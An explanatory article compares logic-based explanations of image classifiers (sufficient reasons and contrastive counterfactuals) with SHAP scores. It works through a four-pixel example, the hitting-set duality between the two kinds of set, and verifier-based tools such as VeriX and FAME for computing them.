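# Logic-based explanations and SHAP values for image classifiers: how they differ, why they disagree, and which people find clearer

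## The three kinds of explanation and the questions they answer

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture, as a grid of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "7". In a Stanford lecture on computer vision, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) give the example of a photograph of 800 by 600 pixels. A computer stores it as 800 × 600 × 3 whole numbers between 0 and 255, with one number each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. A classifier is therefore a mathematical function from pixel values to labels.

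Most image classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic steps whose constants come from training on labelled examples. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) defines such a network as a function that turns a list of input values into a list of scores, one per class. The label is the class with the highest score. The function is usually enormous. One network in the paper's experiments, which only has to recognise handwritten digits, contains roughly 230,000 ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Anyone can run such a function on an image, but reading through its arithmetic won't tell them why the image got its label.

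Explanation methods are meant to fill that gap, and the ones discussed here are local, meaning that each explanation covers one prediction, the label that one classifier gave to one image. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, uses the word in this sense. A global explanation would have to describe how the classifier behaves on images in general, which is much harder.

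Much of the research uses MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels (784 in total).

### Three questions about one prediction

Suppose a classifier labels one of those images "5". A person who asks why could want to know any of the following:

- Which pixels are enough for this answer?
- Which pixels would have to change for another answer?
- How much did each pixel contribute to the answer?

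A sufficient reason, often called an "abductive explanation" or AXp, is a set of pixels that is enough to guarantee the label. As long as these pixels keep their values, the label stays the same, whatever the rest of the picture shows, and the set contains no unnecessary pixels. A logic-based counterfactual, also known as a contrastive explanation or CXp, answers the question about change. It is a set of pixels, again with none unnecessary, that can be changed to flip the label while all the others stay the same. SHAP answers the question of how much by giving every pixel a positive or negative number, using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it.

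Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues (2021), whose system *ASTERYX* produces both sets and scores, argue that the questions people need answered are the ones about sets. In their example, which doesn't involve images, someone whose application has failed wants to know what to change in it, and a score for each item on the form doesn't answer that directly. That seems right, but sets have a limitation too. Each pixel is either in a set or out of it, so a reader can't learn from membership alone whether one pixel mattered more than another.

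The resulting pictures look different. Boumazouza and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the digit 8 from everything else and showed it a 5, which it correctly labelled "not an 8". Their sufficient reason highlights pixels that are enough to guarantee that label. Their counterfactual highlights pixels to invert, dark to bright or bright to dark, so that the label becomes "8", and they note that the result shows a recognisable outline of an 8. Lundberg and Lee start from an image of an 8 and colour it red where areas raise the probability of a given class and blue where they lower it. They then erase up to a fifth of the pixels, chosen by their scores as those that separate an 8 from a 3, to see how far the classifier shifts towards "3".

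The invited talk *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) uses "feature selection" for finding sets of pixels or other inputs, and "feature attribution" for ranking them by importance. A feature is any single input to a classifier, usually a pixel in the case of images. In the talk, sufficient reasons answer "Why?" and contrastive explanations answer "Why not something else?". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the scoring methods, treats explanation as a broad category that includes counterfactuals, rules and examples, and attribution as the narrower problem of splitting one prediction into a contribution from each feature.

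In much of the work on images, "counterfactual" means a newly generated, usually realistic picture that the classifier labels differently. A logic-based counterfactual is only a set of positions in the original picture. It also matters which alternative label a person has in mind. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a traffic-sign classifier that correctly recognises a stop sign. The label it would most easily switch to is "no passing", a fairly harmless mistake. Switching to "60 kph" would be dangerous, but an explanation that accepts any change of label may not address that mistake. The paper also separates "if only" questions (if only these pixels had changed, the label would have flipped) from "even if" questions (even if these pixels change a little, the label holds). Its method addresses "even if"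 questions, for a wrong label that the user picks.

An explanation can also use parts of an image larger than single pixels. LIME, an older scoring method that Lundberg and Lee build on, cuts an image into patches of neighbouring pixels and scores each patch as a unit. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses concepts instead. It looks for the smallest set of concepts that a correct label requires, and for concepts whose erasure changes the label. Coarser units make an explanation shorter but leave out what happens inside each patch or concept.

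### What "formal methods" means here

Formal methods prove that a piece of hardware or software has some property, whereas ordinary testing tries it on examples. The difference is great for images because there are so many possible inputs. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) point out that a classifier could in principle be written as a table with a row for every possible input, and they write one with eight rows for a toy classifier with three binary inputs. If every pixel of an MNIST image is made either black or white, as Boumazouza and colleagues did by cutting the brightness scale at 127, the table would need 2<sup>784</sup> rows, a number with 237 digits.

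Suppose someone claims that 60 particular pixels are enough to guarantee the label "5". The other 724 pixels can take 2<sup>724</sup> combinations of values, so a researcher could try a million of them, get "5" every time, and still have checked only a tiny fraction.

The formal route avoids listing the images. It goes like this:

1. Researchers write the classifier as logical constraints, a collection of statements about the pixel values, the intermediate results and the label that hold together exactly when the classifier would give that label to those pixels.
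2. They add the statement that the 60 pixels have the values they have in the original image.
3. They add the statement that the label is something other than "5".
4. They pass the whole collection to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying every constraint at once.

If the solver finds such values, they describe an image that matches the original on all 60 pixels but gets a different label. This image is a counterexample, so the claim is false. If the solver establishes that no such values exist, the claim is proved for all 2<sup>724</sup> images that match the original on those pixels.

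The constraints can take various forms. For neural networks, *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes an encoding in linear constraints with both continuous and binary variables. When every variable is either true or false, the solver can be a SAT solver. SAT is short for Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A SAT solver finds such an assignment or shows that none exists. No known method is fast on every formula, but *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, traces how solvers since about 2000 have become good enough for everyday use in checking hardware and software. When a modern solver reports that a formula has no solution, it can also write out a proof that a separate program can check.

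Checking a neural network in this way is called verification, and it is a field of its own. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) defines it as checking whether a property holds for every input in a given set. For explanations, the property is usually that the label stays the same. The problem is NP-hard in general, so in practice the time it takes can grow very quickly with the size of the network. De Palma and colleagues therefore allow for a verifier that finds a proof, finds a counterexample, or times out without an answer. On large networks, timeouts are frequent enough to affect the explanations.

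SHAP needs no solver. For their MNIST picture, Lundberg and Lee ran the classifier on 50,000 altered versions of the image and estimated the scores from the outputs. They also prove that only one way of sharing out credit meets three conditions they consider desirable, a result that can be easy to forget when critics describe such methods as lacking guarantees. But the theorem is about the scoring rule. It does not guarantee that every image with the same highest-scoring pixels will get the same label, whereas a sufficient reason does guarantee this for the pixels it contains.

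This also complicates the word "local". Marques-Silva complains that work on scoring methods uses it without a precise definition, and prefers "localized" for the logic-based sets. A sufficient reason starts from one image, but its guarantee covers every possible image with the same values at the pixels in that reason, including images unlike anything a person would photograph or write. How useful the guarantee is depends partly on whether someone looking at a digit cares about those strange images.

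### A four-pixel example

Real images are too big to check by hand, so a tiny one helps. It has four pixels, numbered 1 to 4, each either dark (0) or bright (1). The classifier outputs "yes" when pixel 4 is bright and at least one of pixels 1 and 3 is bright. Otherwise it outputs "no". In symbols, with *x*<sub>1</sub> for the value of pixel 1 and so on, the output is "yes" exactly when

*x*<sub>4</sub> ∧ (*x*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *x*<sub>3</sub>)

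is true, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Pixel 2 does not appear in the formula because the classifier never uses it. That leaves it out of the table as well:

| Pixel 1 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | no |

The classifier labels six of the sixteen possible images "yes", including the one to explain, which is all bright, (1, 1, 1, 1). A classifier this small can be explained without a solver or sampling, so any difference between its explanations must come from their definitions.

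### What remains to settle

On real digits, Boumazouza and colleagues compared the pixels that mattered most in their logic-based sets with those that SHAP ranked highest, and the two matched in fewer than half of cases. Sarpong and Commey think that when two scoring methods disagree, it is usually a mistake to conclude that one is wrong, since each rests on its own assumptions about what it means for a feature to matter. It is less clear whether this reasoning also applies to a disagreement between a score and a proof.

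Boumazouza and colleagues describe their heatmaps as "simpler, clearer and easier to understand and use" than SHAP's, but they based this on a visual comparison and did not test the heatmaps on users. Lundberg and Lee report that SHAP agrees better with human intuition than rival scoring methods, but the people in their studies divided credit for a sickness score and for prize money, and saw no images.

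The remaining questions are why a sufficient reason, a counterfactual and a set of SHAP values can highlight different pixels in the same image, and whether people find one kind of explanation clearer than the others.

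## Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals defined

Sufficient reasons and logic-based counterfactuals are both sets of pixel positions. To define them, let *v* be the original image and *v*<sub>j</sub> the value of its *j*th pixel. The classifier is a function κ (kappa), and *c* is the label it gives the original, so κ(*v*) = *c*. Let *x* be any image of the same size, including random noise.

Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, builds both definitions in two steps, first setting a condition and then ruling out unnecessary pixels. For a sufficient reason, the condition on a set of pixels *X* is

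∀*x*: (*x*<sub>j</sub> = *v*<sub>j</sub> for every *j* in *X*) → κ(*x*) = *c*

where ∀ means "for all" and the arrow means "implies". Every image that agrees with the original on all the pixels in *X* must get the label *c*. For a counterfactual, the condition on a set of pixels *Y* is

∃*x*: (*x*<sub>j</sub> = *v*<sub>j</sub> for every *j* not in *Y*) ∧ κ(*x*) ≠ *c*

where ∃ means "there exists". At least one image must agree with the original on every pixel outside *Y* and get a different label. Logicians call an image like this a witness.

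Marques-Silva calls a set that meets its condition a "weak" explanation, because it may still contain pixels it doesn't need. For example, the set of all the pixels in the image always meets the first condition, even though it explains nothing. The second step therefore requires the set to be minimal. *X* is a sufficient reason if it meets the first condition and no smaller set inside it does, and *Y* is a counterfactual if the same is true for the second condition.

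A set of pixels *X* guarantees the label exactly when no change to the remaining pixels can alter it. If *X* doesn't guarantee the label, then some image matches the original on *X* but gets a different label. That image differs from the original only in pixels outside *X*, so changing those pixels can change the label.

A set of pixels "can flip" the label if changing some of them does so, even if changing all of them does not. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, give an example with three yes/no inputs, which we can treat as pixels. The classifier outputs "yes" when the third pixel is bright and the first two match. Starting from an all-bright image, darkening either of the first two pixels alone changes the answer to "no", but darkening both keeps them matched, so the answer is still "yes". The pair can flip the label under the definition because changing only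 one of its pixels is allowed.

This oddity disappears when the set is minimal. A witness for a minimal set must change every pixel in it, since otherwise a smaller set would have been enough. In a black-and-white image, changing a pixel means inverting it, so Boumazouza and colleagues get the same sets by defining a counterfactual as a set of pixels to invert.

### Minimal does not mean fewest

Minimality here is by inclusion, which means that nothing can come out of the set. Some quite different set may still have fewer members. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, illustrate this with a university admissions classifier that looks at four things: work experience, whether the applicant is applying for the first time, the entrance exam and grades. An applicant with all four gets in, and the decision has three explanations:

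- work experience and good grades
- work experience, a first application and a passed exam
- a first application, a passed exam and good grades

The explanation with work experience, a first application and a passed exam has three parts, but it is minimal because without any one of them the classifier could reject the applicant. The two-part explanation is shorter, but it isn't a subset of this one because it includes grades. The paper is slightly unclear on this point, since its introduction describes these explanations as the "smallest subset" of features that settles the decision, while its formal definition requires only that no part be removable.

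The number of explanations grows with the number of features. Shih and colleagues also explained a classifier that predicts a US congressman's party from 16 votes. One congressman's record had 30 explanations, and the two shortest used nine votes each. Across all the classifier's decisions, explanations used between nine and thirteen votes.

Explanations with the fewest possible features are much harder to compute than inclusion-minimal ones. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, computed both kinds for small neural networks trained on tables of data. On a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, the inclusion-minimal explanations averaged 11.4 features and the smallest possible ones 9.4. On a breast cancer dataset with nine features, the averages were 5.2 and 4.9. These gaps are modest, and the paper concludes that inclusion-minimal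 explanations are the better trade-off. The same comparison wasn't possible for images of MNIST digits, because no search for a fewest-pixel explanation finished within an hour, so the experiment doesn't show how much shorter an explanation of a digit could be.

For networks that only had to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3, the inclusion-minimal explanations contained on average 64% of the 784 pixels, or about 500. One cause is that a pixel can matter because it is blank. Ignatiev and colleagues note that none of their explanations for a handwritten 1 follows the shape of the digit exactly. The strokes of a 1 often cover an area that some 3s cover too, so the explanation has to include blank pixels where a 3 would have ink. Such an explanation is correct, but it will confuse anyone who expects a sufficient reason to trace the digit.

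### The four-pixel image

In the four-pixel example, the classifier outputs "yes" when pixel 4 is bright and at least one of pixels 1 and 3 is bright. In the image to explain, all four pixels are bright.

Fixing pixels 1 and 4 at their current values guarantees a "yes" whatever the other two pixels show. Both pixels are needed. If only pixel 4 is fixed, pixels 1 and 3 could both go dark, and the answer would be "no". If only pixel 1 is fixed, pixel 4 could go dark, with the same result. So {1, 4} is a sufficient reason. The same argument with pixel 3 in place of pixel 1 shows that {3, 4} is also one. There are no others, because any set that guarantees "yes" must keep pixel 4 and at least one of pixels 1 and 3 bright.

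The counterfactuals are {4} and {1, 3}. Darkening pixel 4 alone flips the answer. Darkening only pixel 1 or only pixel 3 doesn't, because the other is still bright, so both have to be darkened.

Pixel 2 is in none of these sets because this classifier never uses it, but a pixel that a classifier does use can also be left out. Marques-Silva's talk describes a decision tree, a classifier that tests one input at a time, with four inputs and the same two sufficient reasons and two counterfactuals for the case it explains. To reach its answer, the tree tests inputs 1, 2 and 4. These three together guarantee the answer, but input 2 is unnecessary because the tree would have given the same answer if that test had gone the other way. Listing every input a classifier tested can therefore give a longer explanation than necessary.

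The sets also depend on the image. If pixel 3 in the four-pixel image is dark and the rest are bright, the same classifier still outputs "yes", but {1, 4} is now the only sufficient reason and the counterfactuals are {1} and {4}. Pixel 3 no longer appears in any of the sets.

### How each kind of set determines the other

For the all-bright image, every sufficient reason shares a pixel with every counterfactual. The sufficient reasons {1, 4} and {3, 4} both share pixel 4 with the counterfactual {4}. {1, 4} shares pixel 1 with the other counterfactual, {1, 3}, and {3, 4} shares pixel 3 with it. Both pixels in each sufficient reason are necessary for this, because {1} and {3} share no pixel with {4}, and {4} shares none with {1, 3}.

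A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection. It is minimal if removing any of its members would stop it from being a hitting set. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the sufficient reasons for a prediction are always exactly the minimal hitting sets of its counterfactuals, and that the counterfactuals are always exactly the minimal hitting sets of its sufficient reasons.

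Every sufficient reason *X* shares at least one pixel with every counterfactual *Y*. Suppose they had no pixel in common. The witness for *Y* matches the original image everywhere outside *Y*, so it would also match on all of *X*. Because *X* is a sufficient reason, the witness would then have the original label, which contradicts the definition of a witness as having a different label.

If a set *H* shares a pixel with every counterfactual, changing the pixels outside *H* can't flip the label, because otherwise some counterfactual would lie entirely outside *H*. So *H* guarantees the label. The hitting sets of the counterfactuals are therefore the sets that guarantee the label, and the minimal ones are the sufficient reasons. The argument also works if sufficient reasons and counterfactuals swap roles.

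The result is older than explainable AI. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) wanted to find the broken parts in a faulty system. The theory starts from conflicts, which *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) defines as sets of components that can't all be fault-free, given what is known about the system. If a torch is switched on and stays dark, the battery, the bulb and the switch can't all be working, so they form a conflict. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. The three diagnoses for the torch are a dead battery, a blown bulb and a bad switch. In an image, the pixel values take the place of the components, a sufficient reason corresponds to a conflict, and a counterfactual corresponds to a diagnosis.

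A complete list of one kind of explanation is therefore enough to work out the other kind without going back to the classifier. Even an incomplete list is useful. If a counterfactual consists of a single pixel, every sufficient reason must contain that pixel, because every sufficient reason shares at least one pixel with every counterfactual. Conversely, a pixel that belongs to every sufficient reason hits them all by itself, so it is a one-pixel counterfactual. In the all-bright image, this is pixel 4. Darwiche and Hirth proved a version of this for yes/no features, showing that if a feature is in every sufficient reason, changing it alone always changes the decision. The result is weaker for greyscale pixels, because at least one new value of the pixel must change the label, but most values might not.

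Ignatiev and colleagues found such pixels when they trained a classifier to tell real MNIST digits from fakes made by an image generator. For one real 6, pixels near the edge were one-pixel counterfactuals. The fakes often had a few grey pixels there and real digits rarely did, so the classifier had learned to treat grey at the edge as a sign of a fake. By the hitting-set result, every sufficient reason for calling this 6 "real" must include those edge pixels. Someone shown only one sufficient reason could easily mistake them for noise, although they are the best clue to how the classifier decides.

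The same paper listed all the explanations for predictions on six datasets of tabular records. Counterfactuals were typically more numerous than sufficient reasons and contained fewer features. The authors suggest that users may prefer counterfactuals because smaller explanations are easier to interpret, but they didn't test this on anyone. For images, it seems doubtful that size determines how easy an explanation is to interpret, because one isolated pixel is the smallest possible explanation and may mean very little to the person looking at it.

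A pixel is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason. By the hitting-set result, this is equivalent to belonging to at least one counterfactual. If we remove a pixel from a sufficient reason, some counterfactual shares no pixel with the remaining ones, so that counterfactual must contain the removed pixel. In the all-bright image, pixels 1, 3 and 4 are relevant and pixel 2 is irrelevant.

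The theorem covers counterfactuals that change the label to any other label. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that it doesn't extend to those aimed at one particular label, which matters for classifiers with many labels. Suppose a digit classifier outputs "5" and someone lists every minimal set of pixels that could change the output to "8". A set that contains at least one pixel from each of these sets rules out an 8, but it may still allow a 3, so it doesn't guarantee the 5.

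### Explanations as contradictions

Ignatiev and colleagues prove their theorem by translating both kinds of explanation into a well-studied problem in logic, the analysis of contradictory formulas. They use the same kinds of statement that a solver receives when it checks a claim about pixels: the classifier's constraints, the claim that the label is different, and one statement per pixel giving its original value. They keep the first two fixed but can drop any of the pixel statements. All together, the statements contradict each other, because the classifier does give the original image its original label.

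A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is a set of droppable statements that contradicts the fixed part, but would not if any statement were taken out of the set. A minimal correction subset (MCS) is a set of droppable statements whose removal ends the contradiction, when removing only some of them would not. For the four-pixel image, the fixed part is that *x*<sub>4</sub> ∧ (*x*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *x*<sub>3</sub>) is false, and the droppable statements are *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1, *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1, *x*<sub>3</sub> = 1 and *x*<sub>4</sub> = 1.

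| Subsets of the pixel statements | In the four-pixel image | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal unsatisfiable subsets | {*x*<sub>1</sub> = 1, *x*<sub>4</sub> = 1} and {*x*<sub>3</sub> = 1, *x*<sub>4</sub> = 1} | Sufficient reasons |
| Minimal correction subsets | {*x*<sub>4</sub> = 1} and {*x*<sub>1</sub> = 1, *x*<sub>3</sub> = 1} | Counterfactuals |

The match is exact. If some pixel values contradict the claim that the label is different, they guarantee the label, which is the condition for a sufficient reason. If dropping some pixel values makes a different label possible, letting those pixels vary can change the label, which is the condition for a counterfactual.

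This helps in practice because programs for finding both kinds of subset already existed. Boumazouza and colleagues use them on black-and-white images of digits, requiring the classifier's formula to hold while allowing pixel values to be dropped. The formula is true exactly when the classifier outputs "yes", so an image labelled "no" contradicts it. To explain a "yes", they negate the formula first.

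### Adversarial examples and generated images

A witness is an altered image with a new label. So is an adversarial example, which someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Marques-Silva's slides equate the two, but *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) defines an adversarial example more strictly, as the image closest to the original among those that get a different label. This definition requires a measure of distance, such as the total change in brightness across all the pixels or the largest change to any one pixel.

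The definition of a counterfactual doesn't involve distance. The smallest possible counterfactual is a single pixel, but changing it from black to white would be obvious on a dark background. An adversarial example might change all 784 pixels by amounts too small to notice. The pixels it changes always contain a counterfactual, but flipping the label by changing only the counterfactual's pixels may take much larger changes. The two ideas coincide if distance means the number of pixels changed, because the pixels that differ in the closest image with a different label then form a counterfactual of the smallest possible size.

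The 2019 paper also proves a version of the hitting-set result for explanations that aren't tied to one image. Its "counterexamples" are sets of feature values that force a different label on every input that has them, whereas a local counterfactual only has to make a different label possible. *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (2024) describes more recent work that returns to the link with adversarial examples in order to explain larger neural networks.

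Generated counterfactual images also differ from counterfactuals in which pixels can change. A generator can redraw the whole picture, whereas a witness must match the original everywhere outside the counterfactual. Inside it, the solver can choose any values that flip the label, however unnatural they look. The set of pixels that differ between a generated image and the original would be able to flip the label, but it would rarely be minimal, because a realistic redrawing changes many pixels that don't have to change for the label to flip.

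If every pixel is either black or white, the set of pixels in a counterfactual fully specifies the change, because each pixel can only be inverted. A greyscale pixel has up to 255 other values, and perhaps only a few of them change the label. The set then gives only the positions to change, and the witness gives the new values, so a picture that highlights the set without the witness is missing part of the change.

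Sufficient reasons have a similar limitation on greyscale images. They fix a pixel at its original value, say 180, when anything above 100 might have worked as well. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (2023) argues that explanations can carry more information when features have more than two values, and Marques-Silva notes that the definitions also work with conditions other than "equals". A range of brightness would be more informative than a single value but harder to show in a picture.

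### Where the names come from

Sufficient reasons grew out of work in the 1950s by Willard Quine and others on simplifying logical formulas. An implicant of a formula is a set of variable values that makes the formula true whatever the other variables are. It is prime if no value can be removed without losing that guarantee. In 2018, Shih and colleagues applied prime implicants to individual decisions and called the result a prime-implicant explanation, or PI-explanation. Because it explains a particular decision, it can only use values that the input has. This is why {3, 4} stops being an explanation when pixel 3 goes dark, even though "pixels 3 and 4 bright" is still a prime implicant of the classifier's formula.

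Later that year Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva arrived at the same sets through abduction, reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it. The observation is the label, the hypotheses are the pixel values, and the classifier is the background theory. The sets are therefore called "abductive explanations", which the 2020 paper shortened to AXps. That paper also defined contrastive explanations, or CXps. The name comes from the computer scientist Tim Miller, who argued that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. The work also appeared under the title *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (2021).

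Darwiche and Hirth introduced "sufficient reason" to this literature in 2020 as a new name for PI-explanations. They credited the definition to the 2018 paper and noted that a study of moral judgments had already used the term. They wanted a name that would fit with two others, "complete reason" and "necessary reason". The complete reason for a decision is all its sufficient reasons joined by "or", which for the all-bright image is the classifier's own formula. A necessary reason is a sufficient reason that is the only one for its decision.

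Marques-Silva treats "AXp", "PI-explanation" and "sufficient reason" as names for the same thing, which seems fair. "Necessary reason", however, is used in more than one sense. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* uses it for contrastive explanations. In that sense, {4} and {1, 3} are necessary reasons for the all-bright image, but in Darwiche and Hirth's sense the image has none, because it has two sufficient reasons.

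## How logic-based explanations are computed for images, and what they guarantee

Most programs that compute sufficient reasons use some form of the deletion algorithm, which starts with every pixel fixed and frees as many as it can. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, give the basic version:

1. Start with a set that contains every pixel. It guarantees the label, because only the original image matches it.
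2. Take one pixel out of the set. Pixels outside the set are free to change.
3. Use a solver to find out whether the label can now change.
4. If it can, put the pixel back. If it can't, leave the pixel free from then on.
5. Go on to the next pixel, and stop when each has had one turn.

In the four-pixel example, the classifier outputs "yes" only when pixel 4 and at least one of pixels 1 and 3 are bright. If all four pixels are bright and the algorithm tests them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, it can free pixel 1 because pixel 3 is still fixed as bright. It can also free pixel 2, which the classifier never uses. It can't free pixel 3, because pixels 1 and 3 could then both be dark, or pixel 4, because darkening that pixel alone would change the answer. The resulting explanation is {3, 4}.

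In the reverse order, the algorithm tests pixel 4 first and has to keep it. It can then free pixel 3, because pixel 1 is still fixed, and it can free pixel 2 as before. It has to keep pixel 1, so the result is {1, 4}. Both sets are sufficient reasons, and only the order of testing determines which one a user sees.

One pass over the pixels is enough to make the set minimal. A pixel goes back into the set when changing only that pixel and pixels already free can produce an image with a different label. The free pixels stay free until the end, so the same image proves that the final set needs the pixel.

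A similar loop finds a counterfactual. It starts with all the pixels free and goes through them one at a time, fixing each one if the remaining free pixels can still flip the label. On the four-pixel image, the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives the counterfactual {4}, and the reverse order gives {1, 3}.

For a digit from MNIST, the deletion algorithm needs 784 solver queries, one per pixel, and each query can be very slow on a neural network. Researchers have therefore changed what step 3 checks. The programs differ in what they let the free pixels do, and this determines what "sufficient" means:

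- The free pixels may take any value, as in the original definition.
- They may move only a small distance from their original values.
- They may take any value, but the proof concerns a simpler model that imitates the classifier.
- They all take one fixed filling, such as black.

### Any value at all

The guarantee is strongest when the free pixels can take any value, but few pixels can be free under that condition. This helps to explain why Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva needed about 500 of the 784 pixels to explain networks that only distinguished between two digits.

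Computing time is the other obstacle. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, note that sufficient reasons can be computed quickly for some kinds of classifier, but are hard to compute for neural networks and for random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote. De Palma and Urban say that meaningful explanations of neural networks require limits on how much the free pixels can change.

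### Small changes only

*VeriX* (2022) introduced a tool that limits the changes in this way and applied it to image benchmarks and to a system for taxiing aircraft. The condition on a set of pixels *X* becomes

∀*x*: (*x*<sub>j</sub> = *v*<sub>j</sub> for every *j* in *X*, and |*x*<sub>j</sub> − *v*<sub>j</sub>| ≤ ε for every other *j*) → κ(*x*) = *c*

where ε (epsilon) is the largest change allowed to any free pixel. As before, *v* is the original image, κ the classifier and *c* the original label. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 1 in these experiments, so an ε of 0.05, a common choice for MNIST, is about 13 of the 255 steps between black and white.

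A set of pixels that guarantees the label whatever values the other pixels take also guarantees it when those pixels change only slightly, but the reverse isn't true. With an ε of 0.05, a black pixel can become very dark grey but never white. If the explanation leaves that pixel out, we know only that faint changes to it and the other free pixels, even all at once, won't change the label. Painting a white stroke across the free area might still turn the digit into another one.

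Stanford's *VeriX* (2024), a short introduction to the tool, illustrates the idea with a handwritten 2, which may become a different digit if white pixels turn black or black ones turn white. The example is helpful, but these changes are much bigger than those the proofs usually cover.

The explanation can even be empty. Suppose the four pixels could be grey and the classifier counted any pixel above half brightness as bright. With an ε of 0.25, every pixel in the all-bright image would still count as bright after any allowed change, so the algorithm could free all four, even though the classifier uses three of them. FAME's experiments average only over images whose label can change within ε, because an empty explanation is enough for the others.

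The size of a small-distance explanation therefore partly measures how fragile the prediction is. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) found that explanation size helps detect misclassified images and images unlike those the network was trained on.

Anchors and SIS are two older methods that look for sufficient or nearly sufficient sets by sampling values for the other features instead of using a solver. Bassan and colleagues checked their results on 100 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and aeroplanes) and GTSRB (traffic signs). The sets from Anchors were truly sufficient for 25% of the MNIST images, 3% of the CIFAR-10 images and 17% of the traffic signs. SIS did worse on all three. Anchors took about half a second per MNIST image,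 while Bassan and colleagues' own verified method took two minutes. Anchors was designed only to be right with high probability, so failing this stricter test doesn't mean it failed at its aim, but its output can't replace a proof.

### The order of testing changes the size

On real images, the order of testing affects both which pixels an explanation contains and how many. Programs generally test the pixels that seem least important first, because this may free many of them before freeing another could change the network's prediction. VeriX ranked pixels by how sensitive the network was to each. Its successor VeriX+, the system in the paper by Wu and colleagues, ranked them with computed bounds on the network's output and cut the size of explanations by 38% on GTSRB.

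De Palma and Urban compared several pixel orders on the same images and the same traffic-sign network, which has only 20 ReLUs. VeriX's order gave explanations averaging 737 pixels, the VeriX+ order gave 357, and the best of their own orders gave 352. The images have 1,024 pixels, so the average explanation covers most of the image or about a third of it, depending on the order. Solvers can normally finish their queries on such a small network, so even the larger explanations should contain no removable pixel.

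Choosing a good order is also somewhat circular. As Boumazouza and colleagues point out in *FAME*, it requires knowing in advance which pixels matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

### Making the checks faster

One way to save time is to avoid the slowest kind of solver. Verification tools fall into roughly three groups. An adversarial attack searches quickly for an image that changes the label, but proves nothing if it fails. An incomplete verifier calculates bounds on the network's scores. If the lower bound for the original label is above the upper bound for every other label, the label cannot change. If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive. A complete verifier can settle every question given enough time, often by splitting it into cases based on whether particular ReLUs are on or off.

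In the talk *Leveraging Verification to Enhance Formal Explainable AI for Neural Networks*, Boumazouza (2025) presents joint work with the other FAME authors that chains the three, so that the complete verifier handles only the queries the other two leave unresolved. With the complete verifier alone, an MNIST explanation took 3,877 seconds on average, or about five seconds for each of the 784 queries. Chaining cut the average time to 1,783 seconds and the calls to the complete verifier to 143. Freeing pixels in batches then cut the time to 496 seconds. The explanations stayed about the same size, averaging about 112 pixels before and 111 after.

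Pixels that are safe to free individually may not be safe to free together, as with pixels 1 and 3 in the four-pixel image. A program that ran 784 separate tests at once and freed every pixel that passed would therefore get wrong answers. VeriX+ avoids this by testing a group of pixels together. If the label can't change, the program frees them all after a single query. If it can, the program splits the group in half and tries again. Wu and colleagues report that their system cut the time on MNIST by 90%.

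FAME uses the numbers inside an incomplete verifier's proof instead of only its verdict. For each rival label *i*, the verifier supplies a bound on how far that label's score could rise above the original label's, and the bound is a sum with one term per pixel. The program can free a set of pixels *A* in one go if

*b*<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j in A</sub> *c*<sub>ij</sub> ≤ 0 for every rival label *i*

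where *b*<sub>i</sub> is the value of the bound at the original image, negative when there is room to spare, and *c*<sub>ij</sub> is the most that changing pixel *j* within the limit could add.

The paper works through the first step of a small example. Two rival labels have margins of 10 and 20, and there are three candidate pixels:

| Pixel | Most it could add for rival 1 | Most it could add for rival 2 | Largest share of a margin used |
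|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| B | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| C | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME first frees pixel C, which uses up the smallest share of any margin. It frees A next, bringing the totals to 5 and 11. Adding B would raise the first total to 12, over the margin of 10, so B stays fixed for now. The program then recalculates the bounds while letting only a limited number of further pixels change. This tightens the bounds and often lets it free more pixels.

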